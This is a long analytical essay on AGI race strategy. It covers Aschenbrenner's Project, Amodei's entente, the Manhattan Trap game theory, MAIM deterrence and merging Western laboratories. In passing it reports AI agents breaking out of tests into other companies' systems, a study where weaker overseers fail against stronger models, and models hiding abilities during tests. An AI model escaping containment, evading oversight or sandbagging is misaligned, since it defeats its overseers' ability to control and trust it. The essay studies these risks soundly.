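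Neither precedent worked as well as the plan requires. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation, even with Britain, which then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Atoms for Peace spread military knowledge along with reactors. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

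Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties gives China a good reason to refuse the deal he wanted to offer it. He rejected treaties because a state that could gain dominance by breaking one would break it. After an American victory, the United States would be that state, and nobody would be strong enough to hold it to its promise not to interfere in China's affairs. If China accepted anyway because it had no choice, the United States would resemble the conqueror in *Leviathan*, who spares the defeated as long as they obey.

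### A forecast and a recommendation

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive. He thinks the government will take over AI development, whether or not anybody likes it, because no state would leave its most important weapon to a San Francisco start-up. He also calls the Project the only sane option, which is a separate claim, since governments often do predictable but unwise things and fail to adopt wise proposals.

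Aschenbrenner based the forecast mainly on two historical examples. In February 2020 hardly any officials took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted to spend more than a tenth of GDP. The Manhattan Project also began late. Einstein warned Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort to build a bomb did not start until December 1941. The government eventually acted in both cases, but governments have seen the threat of climate change for decades and never mobilised as they did in a war. Aschenbrenner cited climate treaties only as evidence that states fail to cooperate. He had no way to tell in advance which pattern AI would follow.

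Aschenbrenner accepted that if the Project were inevitable, recommending it could affect only its timing and quality. He said the open questions were when the government would notice, which allies would join and whether the people in charge would be competent. He thought an early start was better, because if the government stepped in during the intelligence explosion, the weights would already have been stolen. But calling the Project inevitable also makes the alternatives look unrealistic without arguing against them. A reader who thinks the government might leave the companies separate, regulate them or negotiate with China needs a reason to prefer the Project to each of these, but the chapter mostly compares it with control by private chief executives who answer to nobody.

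### Would the old checks still work?

Aschenbrenner called his defence of government control "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, who thought that institutions that had lasted for generations deserved more trust than new ones. He argued that the American military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power. The constitution, the courts and a shared commitment to democracy prevent this, as do generals who would refuse an illegal order, and no company has comparable restraints.

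These checks have worked partly because somebody planning a coup needs thousands of soldiers and officials to go along with it and cannot be sure that they will. Aschenbrenner saw that AI would remove this obstacle for a chief executive whose staff were mostly machines. In his chapter on China, he also warned that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would never have to fear a coup or a rebellion. He did not apply the same reasoning to an American president. If machines that obey the top of the chain of command did the fighting, a general's refusal to carry out an order would no longer matter. Bullock and colleagues later raised the same worry about AI agents in the civil service.

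Nuclear command is also a strange model for restraint, since an American president can order a launch without asking Congress or a court. Secrecy weakens the checks that remain. Most members of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and neither did the vice-president. To avoid repeating this, Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the Project's senior officials. Senators could then reject a bad candidate, but they would not see what confirmed officials later asked the AI to do.

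The lesser evil premise therefore depends on whether the AI would refuse an unlawful order from the president, and whether anybody outside the executive could verify this, as well as on how Congress compares with a company board. Aschenbrenner did ask how the checks and balances would work, and he complained that almost nobody had tried to find out, but he had already said that the government should take control "regardless of the Administration".

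### The securitisation critique

Soon after *Situational Awareness* appeared, one critic argued that it would help to create the dangerous world it described. The argument drew on securitisation theory, which some scholars of international relations use to explain how an issue becomes a matter of security. Somebody with authority declares that the issue threatens a group's survival, and if the audience agrees, measures that would normally be unacceptable become acceptable. The number of deaths does not determine which issues are treated this way. Nobody expects a country to bomb a power station just across its border because the air pollution kills ten of its people a year, but many would expect it to attack the launch site of a missile that killed five.

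The critic relied on a 2023 doctoral thesis by the political scientist Nathan Sears. Sears examined attempts to persuade the great powers that atomic weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change, AI and other dangers threatened all of humanity. These attempts tended to fail when governments came to see the issue as a threat to their own nation from its rivals. After 1945, for example, the wish to stay ahead in nuclear weapons defeated the plan for international control. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity", and concluded that Aschenbrenner was encouraging the response that had failed before.

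On this view, predicting a race helps to cause one. An American official who reads that China will inevitably compete has a reason to start first, and a Chinese official who reads the same essay may draw the same conclusion. Once both governments believe that national survival depends on winning, a joint laboratory such as MAGIC becomes almost impossible, and slowing down becomes hard to argue for, even with a comfortable lead.

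Word counts can measure an author's emphasis but not its effect on governments. The United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so the national security view of AI did not begin with Aschenbrenner. If superintelligence would give one country power over all the others, governments would probably notice that without him. But the critique does weaken his use of inevitability as an argument. If officials start the Project because they believe it is inevitable, the forecast will come true even though it was not good evidence for the policy.

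The critic also expected AGI to be so expensive that only a frightened government would pay for it, in which case avoiding the fear would delay AGI considerably. That prediction now looks wrong. As The New Atlantis pointed out, private firms committed $500 billion over four years to Stargate, a data centre project, in January 2025. As a share of the American economy, that is roughly as much per year as the Manhattan or Apollo project cost at its peak. Private spending has grown a great deal since then. This private funding also removes one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for the Project, because he expected that Congress would have to provide the money.

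### The forecasts in December 2026

Other critics thought that AGI was much further away. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, listed four "leaps of faith" behind the 2027 date. Aschenbrenner had assumed that GPT-4 was the equal of a bright high-school student, that language models could reason, that researchers would overcome a shortage of training data, and that they would stop the models from inventing facts. As evidence for these doubts, Kannegieter noted that GPT-4 got at most 10 per cent of some arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits, and that the best score on a set of abstract puzzles was 43 per cent, against a human average of 84.

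Most of these doubts did not last. By November 2026 AI was outperforming people with PhDs at intellectual tasks, as Aschenbrenner had predicted. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker writer Stephen Witt's list of Aschenbrenner's successful forecasts: spending on AI infrastructure rivals the American defence budget, Chinese spies have targeted AI companies, and traditional software firms are struggling. Aschenbrenner also expected AI to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2026. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put the annualised revenue of Anthropic alone at over $65 billion.

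Kannegieter's political warning has held up better than his technical one. He thought that leaders who believed an existential contest would be over in three years could justify almost anything. He compared this to the domino theory, the belief that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow, which helped draw the United States into Vietnam. His warning applies even if the danger is real, because leaders can overreact to real dangers too.

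In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. He later predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 in a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). His fund, which was betting on Anthropic, had lost 65 per cent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September. He profits if others come to share his expectations, which is a reason to check his forecasts against other evidence. But he has staked a great deal on those forecasts, so his financial interest is little reason to doubt his sincerity.

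The political forecast has done worse so far, though its time is not up. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, and the Project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. As of December 2026, there is no merged project. The frightening demonstrations he expected have happened, including AI agents that broke out of tests and into other companies' systems, but the federal government responded with a task force. The companies have been moving further from a merger. Mowshowitz (2026) recorded in *AI #195* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in November, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released competing models that month. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, was still urging the American left to demand nationalisation.

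Aschenbrenner's claim that a government AI project was "inevitable" was too strong. AI has now reached several of the milestones that he thought would prompt the government to act, but the government still treats the laboratories as separate companies. He could say that governments always act late and then all at once, and that may turn out to be true.

### How far behind is China?

Aschenbrenner's plan requires a wide American lead, ideally about two years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lead on 3 December 2026 by comparing models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. For each open model, he found the first day a closed model had reached the same score on a common index of AI progress.

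The best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind the frontier, at 177 days.

Other estimates of the gap are somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average gap between open and closed models at about four months. In cybersecurity, where a lead might matter most in a conflict, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that China's GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

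None of these figures exactly measures the gap between the two countries. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka noted, and Chinese companies may have some too. Benchmarks also don't measure how many chips a country has to run its models on, which would matter a great deal once AI systems were doing the research. The true gap could be twice as long as Raschka's figure, but it is very unlikely to be as long as two years.

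In 2024, when many people in the industry thought export controls had put China out of the race, Aschenbrenner warned that it would match American models unless the laboratories improved their security. He deserves some credit for this, but the benchmarks cannot show whether China caught up by stealing, by copying American models' outputs, or by its own research. He was wrong about open models. He expected them to fall a couple of years behind as clusters became more expensive and companies stopped publishing their methods, so he thought people overrated their importance. If a Chinese company gives away a model three months after an American one reaches the same level, guarding American weights protects the lead for about three months.

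These estimated leads are too short for the six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner thought might be necessary. If the United States were 93 days ahead and paused for six months while China continued at the same pace, China would end up about three months ahead. Even on the longest estimate, for cybersecurity, the pause would use up nearly all of the lead. He might answer that a Project begun in 2024 would have kept the gap wide, but one begun now would have to create the lead before using it, which would mean moving faster during the period when he thought caution mattered most.

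The laboratories already seem to find the decision difficult. Allen (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models, and that some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Others complained that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, noted that Amodei had called for laws to pace AI development and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. So a private company may slow down a little without a government project, though none has yet given up a six-month lead to do so.

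A smaller example of the benefits of a lead came the same week. After AI systems made advances in breaking encryption, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies joined the American government in urging everybody to move quickly to encryption that can resist such attacks. Mowshowitz remarked that such discoveries could be terrifying if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. The lead gave defenders a warning, and the companies coordinated without merging. But replacing the world's encryption takes years, and Raschka estimates that the models anybody can download are about three months behind.

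## The democratic coalition and the objection that racing defeats its purpose, 2024–2026

Four months after *Situational Awareness*, Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* made another case for winning the race to advanced AI. The essay was mostly about the diseases that AI might cure and the poverty it might end. But Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to help democracy and peace in the same way, because dictators could also use it for surveillance and propaganda. He found AI-powered dictatorship "too terrible to contemplate" and concluded that a coalition of democracies, working closely with private companies, had to be ahead when powerful AI arrived.

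Amodei preferred the term "powerful AI" to AGI. He used it to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

### The stick and the carrot

Amodei offered his "entente strategy" as a current guess, and took the name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation. The coalition would first secure its chip supply, build larger AI systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick), while offering more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in return for their support (the carrot). Eventually its worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to accept the same bargain and stop competing.

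Amodei's best case was an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He admitted that this would be very difficult and would take extraordinarily wise decisions about how to combine threats with rewards.

The plan shares only the structure of Hobbes's argument and relies on all five premises. But Hobbes would have objected to the choice of authority. He thought allies who unite against a common enemy fall out once the enemy is gone. A successful entente would leave its members in that position. They would then have to decide who controls the most powerful systems, and the United States, which has most of the leading laboratories, would have the strongest claim.

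The history since 1991 is also discouraging. As Amodei noted, the final triumph of liberal democracy that Francis Fukuyama predicted has not happened, and trade did not liberalise China. For 1991 to be "eternal", AI would therefore have to preserve a lead that military and economic superiority did not.

### Limits on the democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei kept the main parts of the strategy. He still wanted a democratic coalition to gain predominance in powerful AI so that it could defend itself against autocracies and contain them. He thought that refusing to sell China chips and chip-making tools was perhaps the most important step, because China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. By the end of the year the best Chinese models were only about three months behind on benchmarks, so the lead in chips had not produced a comparable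 lead in models.

He was also sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but made an exception for biological weapons because even dictatorships do not want terrorists to have them. Later in 2026, the contacts between Washington and Beijing covered more subjects than he had expected to be useful.

In his biggest addition, Amodei warned that the coalition's own members might use AI to seize power. He ranked democracies second among the actors who might do so, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of his own industry. He feared that AI would let a handful of people bypass the safeguards that stop a democracy from using its army and spies against its own citizens. He compared democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

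He therefore wanted laws, and possibly a constitutional amendment, to forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda by AI. Existing law might not be enough, because the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could infer each citizen's loyalties from the recordings. He thought that fully autonomous weapons had legitimate uses but needed great caution and oversight, perhaps from outside the executive branch. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War soon showed how hard it would be for a company to insist on such limits.

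This defends the lesser evil premise better than Aschenbrenner did, because Amodei applied the worry about obedient machines to his own side. It also answers part of a complaint in Current Affairs, whose critic found the strategy a shockingly simple contest between good democracies and bad autocracies. But limits on domestic use do little to address the critic's other point, that Amodei was handing this power to an American government that was itself attacking other countries.

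Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged Amodei's essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements. That is about right on strategy, but one assumption seems to have changed. In 2024 Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people imagined, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. In 2026 he warned that this loop had already started and could give the leader a "runaway advantage". This makes second place more frightening, which strengthens the case for racing, but it also leaves less time to correct mistakes. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, democracies have to move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

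### A Manhattan Project for Congress

A month after Amodei's first essay, a much simpler proposal reached Congress. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 members of the commission approved the report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China.

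The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) reported that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), the commissioner Michael Kuiken said it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. He said the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, but the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

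The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part describes superintelligence, so the commission was asking for a race to superintelligence. Its recommendation did not mention how to control a superintelligence, who would command it or what allies would receive. As a Hobbesian argument, it is incomplete because the commission took the rivalry for granted and recommended what Hobbes called anticipation, but proposed no authority that would end the rivalry afterwards.

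### A race without a winner

Max Tegmark had already replied to Amodei in October 2024, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He wrote that some supporters of the entente privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". But he thought the strategy was against American interests whatever one's ethics or view of China.

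Tegmark called the race to AGI a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but both sides lose the race to AGI if either finishes before anyone knows how to control the result. He accepted that AI could do decisive harm but disputed the premise that it can be controlled, since a coalition cannot rule the world with a weapon it cannot control.

This also weakens the premise about unenforceable promises, since governments that understood the danger would hold back for their own sake, as Yudkowsky had argued in Time. But instead of an alliance ready to bomb data centres, Tegmark proposed that each country set safety standards for AI, as it does for medicines, and require its companies to show that they could control a system before building it. China would have its own reason to do this, because the Communist Party does not want a Chinese company to build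 something that could overthrow it. Companies could still develop what Tegmark called tool AI, meaning systems that people can control.

The objection may overstate how hard AI is to control. In 2026 Amodei rejected the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He thought its proponents mistook a vague conceptual argument for proof. In his experience, models pick up many humanlike motives from their training data and do not pursue a single goal with perfect consistency. He still accepted that the risk was real and that AI could become dangerous in other ways, for instance by developing a paranoid or violent personality.

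Some evidence supports Tegmark's pessimism. He and several colleagues later studied whether a weaker model, the "Guard", can oversee a stronger one, the "Houdini". When the Houdini was 400 points stronger on the Elo scale that chess players use, the Guard succeeded about half the time in debates and much less often in the three other settings. These were games between existing models, so they are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. But they show that oversight can get worse as the gap in ability grows, which matters if AI improves quickly.

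Still, "no winner" is true only if the chance of controlling superintelligence is close to zero. If it were 90 per cent, the race would probably have a winner, and a government that feared defeat enough might accept the risk. Tegmark has complained that part of the AI safety community reasons this way, arguing that superintelligence is coming anyway, so their own group should build it safely first. A persuasive reply to them has to work even if control is fairly likely.

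### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) granted supporters of a race two assumptions: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They argued that if both are true, a race is likely to be ruinous.

The first risk is that racing leads to war. Aschenbrenner had already admitted that a project able to defeat nuclear deterrence would tempt rivals to strike first. Katzke and Futerman added that a rival might attack data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. They pointed out that Amodei's talk of military superiority and an "eternal 1991" gives China a clear reason to worry. They also cited a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

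The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might believe that it could win, but only if the race was so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could no longer keep up by stealing the work.

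The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely it is overall, but argued that the first assumption makes it more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals could copy each advance or intervene in time, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage therefore depends on a very sudden leap, which would also leave researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control. An AI strong enough to defeat the Chinese military could also defeat the American one.

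Finally, victory could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. The few people in control of the system would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. An AI that refused unconstitutional orders might prevent a coup, but nobody has worked out how to design such an AI, and a secret crash programme would leave little time to do so.

### Two games

Many supporters of a race would accept all of this and reply that the race will happen anyway, because it is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman thought it was a trust dilemma. The tables below show the difference, with the American payoff first in each pair. The numbers in the first are illustrative, and those in the second are Katzke and Futerman's. (They print the 2 and the 0 in the opposite order, but their argument requires the lone racer to get the 2.)

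Prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Trust dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two tables differ only in the payoff for racing while the other country holds back, which is 12 in the first and 2 in the second. In the first table, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. In the second, a country that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too, since 10 is more than 2. If it expects the other to race, it does better by racing, since 1 is more than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the countries need only enough trust to reach the first, which is better for both.

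In Hobbes's terms, the first game is about competition and the second is about diffidence. If the second game describes the rivals' situation, they need an inspector who can reassure them, which is much less to ask for than a sovereign who punishes cheating that would otherwise benefit them. Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the premise about unenforceable promises. They also attack the premises of feasible control and lesser evil, but accept the threat premise for the sake of argument.

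How good would the inspections have to be? Let $p$ be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth $10p$ on average and racing is worth $2p + (1 - p)$, so a country should hold back if

$$10p > 1 + p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

An 11 per cent chance of restraint would be enough, which fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect. But the result depends on the 0 for the country left behind. They describe being at an adversary's mercy as one of the worst outcomes a state can imagine. If it is worth −50 and the other payoffs stay the same, the condition becomes

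$$10p - 50(1 - p) > 1 + p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{51}{59} \approx 0.86.$$

The inspectors would now have to be fairly convincing. Katzke and Futerman could answer that the payoff when both sides race should also be much worse, since a race might end in war or extinction, which would lower the threshold again. Their conclusion therefore holds if both sides racing is nearly as bad as losing, but it is much weaker if a government thinks it would probably survive a race.

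The governments must also agree about the risk. Suppose sole control of a superintelligence is worth 12 and losing control of it is worth −38, with the other payoffs fixed. At a 20 per cent risk of losing control, racing alone is worth $0.8 \times 12 - 0.2 \times 38 = 2$, as in the trust dilemma. At a 2 per cent risk it is worth 11, which is more than the 10 from mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A government with a low estimate of the risk would race whatever the other did, and a more cautious rival that knew this would have to race as well.

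Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational state could end up racing. The United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back, an outcome it considers equally bad, so it builds. The other dangers of racing could reverse this decision. For example, an additional 15 per cent chance of a disastrous war along the way would raise the total risk of building to $1 - 0.9 \times 0.85 = 23.5$ per cent, making it safer to hold back. A treaty that reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would also make it safer to hold back.

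Whether such a treaty is possible depends partly on what inspectors would have to see. Katzke and Futerman drew on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies that are widely used and have similar civilian and military versions. Katzke and Futerman conceded that this rules out a treaty on AI in general. But they thought that a superintelligence project would stand out because of its large data centres, and that economies would not yet depend on superintelligence because it did not exist.

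That distinction has become harder to draw. The companies with the largest data centres use them both to serve customers and to develop stronger models. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI was already speeding up model development at Anthropic. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make verification harder.

Their model also starts with two countries that have yet to choose whether to race. Once both are racing, the first to stop gets the worst payoff in the table, which is Hobbes's problem of the party that performs first. They suggested that common knowledge of the danger might solve this problem, and that the fear of war "may be enforcement enough".

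### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and proposed an "AI Leviathan" in a 2023 paper, turned this fear into a strategy. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They accepted the premises about threat and rivalry. They also agreed that treaties fail without a threat of force, so they had little hope for a voluntary halt. But they denied that one authority could take control.

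Hendrycks and colleagues imagined the commission's Manhattan Project as a compound in the American desert. It would be easily visible to satellites, and a large fraction of its top researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. They argued that China would sabotage the project before learning whether the Americans would dominate China or lose control of their AI, since either could be fatal. The United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the two powers' position.

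They listed the attacks in order of escalation. Spies would first read a laboratory's messages. Insiders or hackers would then covertly sabotage training so that the finished model performed disappointingly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, followed by missiles only if these failed. The last step was a wider war. Defence would be difficult, because building the data centres underground might take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would not stop a traitor or a hacker.

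Hendrycks and colleagues thought states would have to work to maintain the arrangement. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable, and AI powers would similarly have to avoid fortifying their data centres. They should also build the data centres away from cities, make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and let inspectors tell ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. AI inspectors might be able to examine secret code and report only whether it complied. To keep states vulnerable to one another, the paper recommends protecting model weights against well-funded terrorists, but not against the best efforts of the strongest states. Aschenbrenner wanted the weights protected against those states too.

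This arrangement closely resembles Hobbes's description of kings who face one another like gladiators. It has no sovereign, and peace depends on each party being able to hurt the others. Its great advantage over the entente is that it doesn't require anyone to win the AI race first.

### When to strike, what to see and where to stop

An AI project becomes dangerous gradually, so deterring one lacks the clear trigger that nuclear deterrence has in a missile launch, which radar can detect. Hendrycks and colleagues worried most about what they called an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research with no human help. But a laboratory might go from 90 per cent automation to 100 per cent without outsiders noticing, or even agreeing on how to measure it. A rival that strikes early will be attacking something close to a normal business, while one that waits for proof may be too late, especially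 if the AI has improved the laboratory's defences by then.

Sabotage is hardest to time in the most dangerous case, when progress is fast enough to give someone a decisive lead, because the period in which it would work may be very short. If progress is slow, a rival has months to notice and respond, but it can probably also catch up without sabotage.

Supporters can answer that a rival does not need certainty, because an escalation ladder is meant to let it start with small, covert attacks and do more as its suspicions grow. Hendrycks and colleagues also thought that spying on AI companies was easy, and that most of them could be penetrated through an unknown flaw in an iPhone or a messaging program. That was plausible in 2025, but if a government took over a laboratory, it would fix this weakness first, and a rival cannot use satellites to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary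 use.

Covert sabotage does not deter a laboratory that thinks it has had bad luck, because the laboratory will try again. Hendrycks and colleagues counted it as an advantage that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, since an attacker can pass sabotage off as an accident. But to deter the laboratory, the attacker has to reveal what it did, and then it loses the deniability that was supposed to prevent retaliation. A laboratory might also blame a rival for a failure that nobody caused.

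Sabotage is also a much weaker punishment than a nuclear strike. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, while one that starts a forbidden AI project might lose some months of work. If each attack delays the project by three months and the attackers need four months to find another way in, the project still gains a month each time. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's centrifuges without ending its nuclear programme. The attackers could move on to missiles, but bombing a data centre in Texas would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and the United States might not believe a promise to stop there.

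The philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues cited these cases in their paper to show that fear of a rising rival makes leaders contemplate extreme measures. But neither attack took place, and both countries built nuclear weapons. Governments may therefore tolerate a rival's dangerous project far longer than the theory predicts, particularly when the rival can retaliate.

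Still, the threat of sabotage is a serious objection to the entente even if sabotage might fail. A president deciding whether to race would have to consider even a moderate chance that China would cripple the project or start a war over it. Hendrycks and colleagues thus make a stronger case that a bid for monopoly is dangerous than that mutual sabotage would be stable.

They did not want the standoff to last for decades. They hoped that once AI had made both sides richer and relations had improved, states could develop superintelligence slowly, under multilateral supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits. The supervising body would have to be able to stop a member that tried to get ahead of the others. Deterrence might give states time to create such a body, but they would still have to work out how to restrain members as powerful as the United States and China, a problem that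 Hausenloy and colleagues left open in their design for MAGIC.

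## Whether to merge the Western laboratories, 2024–2025

Aschenbrenner predicted that the American laboratories would merge into one government-backed project, but he spent little time on whether a merger would make anyone safer. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson addressed that question in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note they updated in March 2025. They defined centralising as either merging all the existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. Both would require heavy American government involvement, though not necessarily outright nationalisation. They used "Western" to mean roughly "American".

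The case for a merger is that several developers endanger one another and everyone else, so one body should absorb them all. This argument has the same structure as Hobbes's, although Hadshar and Davidson do not mention him. But unlike Hobbes's rivals, laboratories in California already have a government above them. The US government can punish a company that breaks its word, so the premise that promises cannot be enforced is weak within a single country. Advocates of a merger therefore have to explain why regulating several laboratories would not be enough.

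### Racing at home and abroad

A laboratory that fears losing to a competitor may neglect safety, and a single Western project would have no competitor at home. Hadshar and Davidson thought the safety gain from merging might be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other. A regulator could also slow several laboratories down together, for example by requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable model. And competition sometimes makes companies more careful. They scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

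That last condition is hard to meet. Customers can tell when a chatbot is rude or unreliable, but not whether it hides its abilities during tests. Competition probably does more to fix the faults that customers notice than the ones that could cause a catastrophe.

A later economic model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), also gives mixed results on consolidation. In the model, when the market is above a critical size, firms race to AGI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. Consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. But giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and it raises the risk of doom on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. A merger removes competitors but also gives the remaining project more chips, so its overall effect depends on the market's initial size.

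The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all the Western chips might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, perhaps more efficiently. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 30, and a merger would cut the time remaining by a quarter. If only the United States merges its laboratories, it reaches AGI in 18 months and its lead doubles from 6 months to 12. If both countries merge their laboratories, China gets there in 22.5 months, so the American lead shrinks to 4.5 months and everybody has less time to prepare.

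Hadshar and Davidson listed other ways the plan could go wrong. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A president who had merged the laboratories to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, however large the lead.

Some readers of the note doubted that pooling chips would speed up the work. One pointed out that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, debugging and which ideas to try, and that the best-run of several competing companies is likely to make them better than a single merged company. Another cited nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until one reactor design won most of the government funding and progress slowed. A third replied that progress may have slowed because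 fusion needed better magnets and materials. The Manhattan Project doesn't settle the matter, because it did not merge competing companies that were already spending billions on the bomb.

Some people have called for a single project because they fear losing control of AI, and others because they want to beat China. If a merger would slow the work down, only the first group should welcome the delay.

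### One target or several

Security was Aschenbrenner's main reason for expecting a merger. If several laboratories have similar models, a thief can steal from the one with the weakest defences. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could spend more on protection than any one laboratory and get more help from the intelligence agencies.

However, Hadshar and Davidson argued that a national project would attract more serious attacks, which might start earlier, before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a project much bigger than the laboratories it replaced could be easier to get into. They concluded that the weights would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them, and they did not know which effect would be larger. A criminal gang or a poor state cannot increase its efforts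 in the same way, so a merger is more likely to keep the weights from such thieves than from China.

The most detailed evidence on security comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who spent a year studying how the United States could protect a national superintelligence project. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

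A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's security. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights from the company's servers unnoticed. The researcher said that both went unfixed for months after staff reported them. Insights about algorithms are also worth stealing. Researchers thought that a single one might make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

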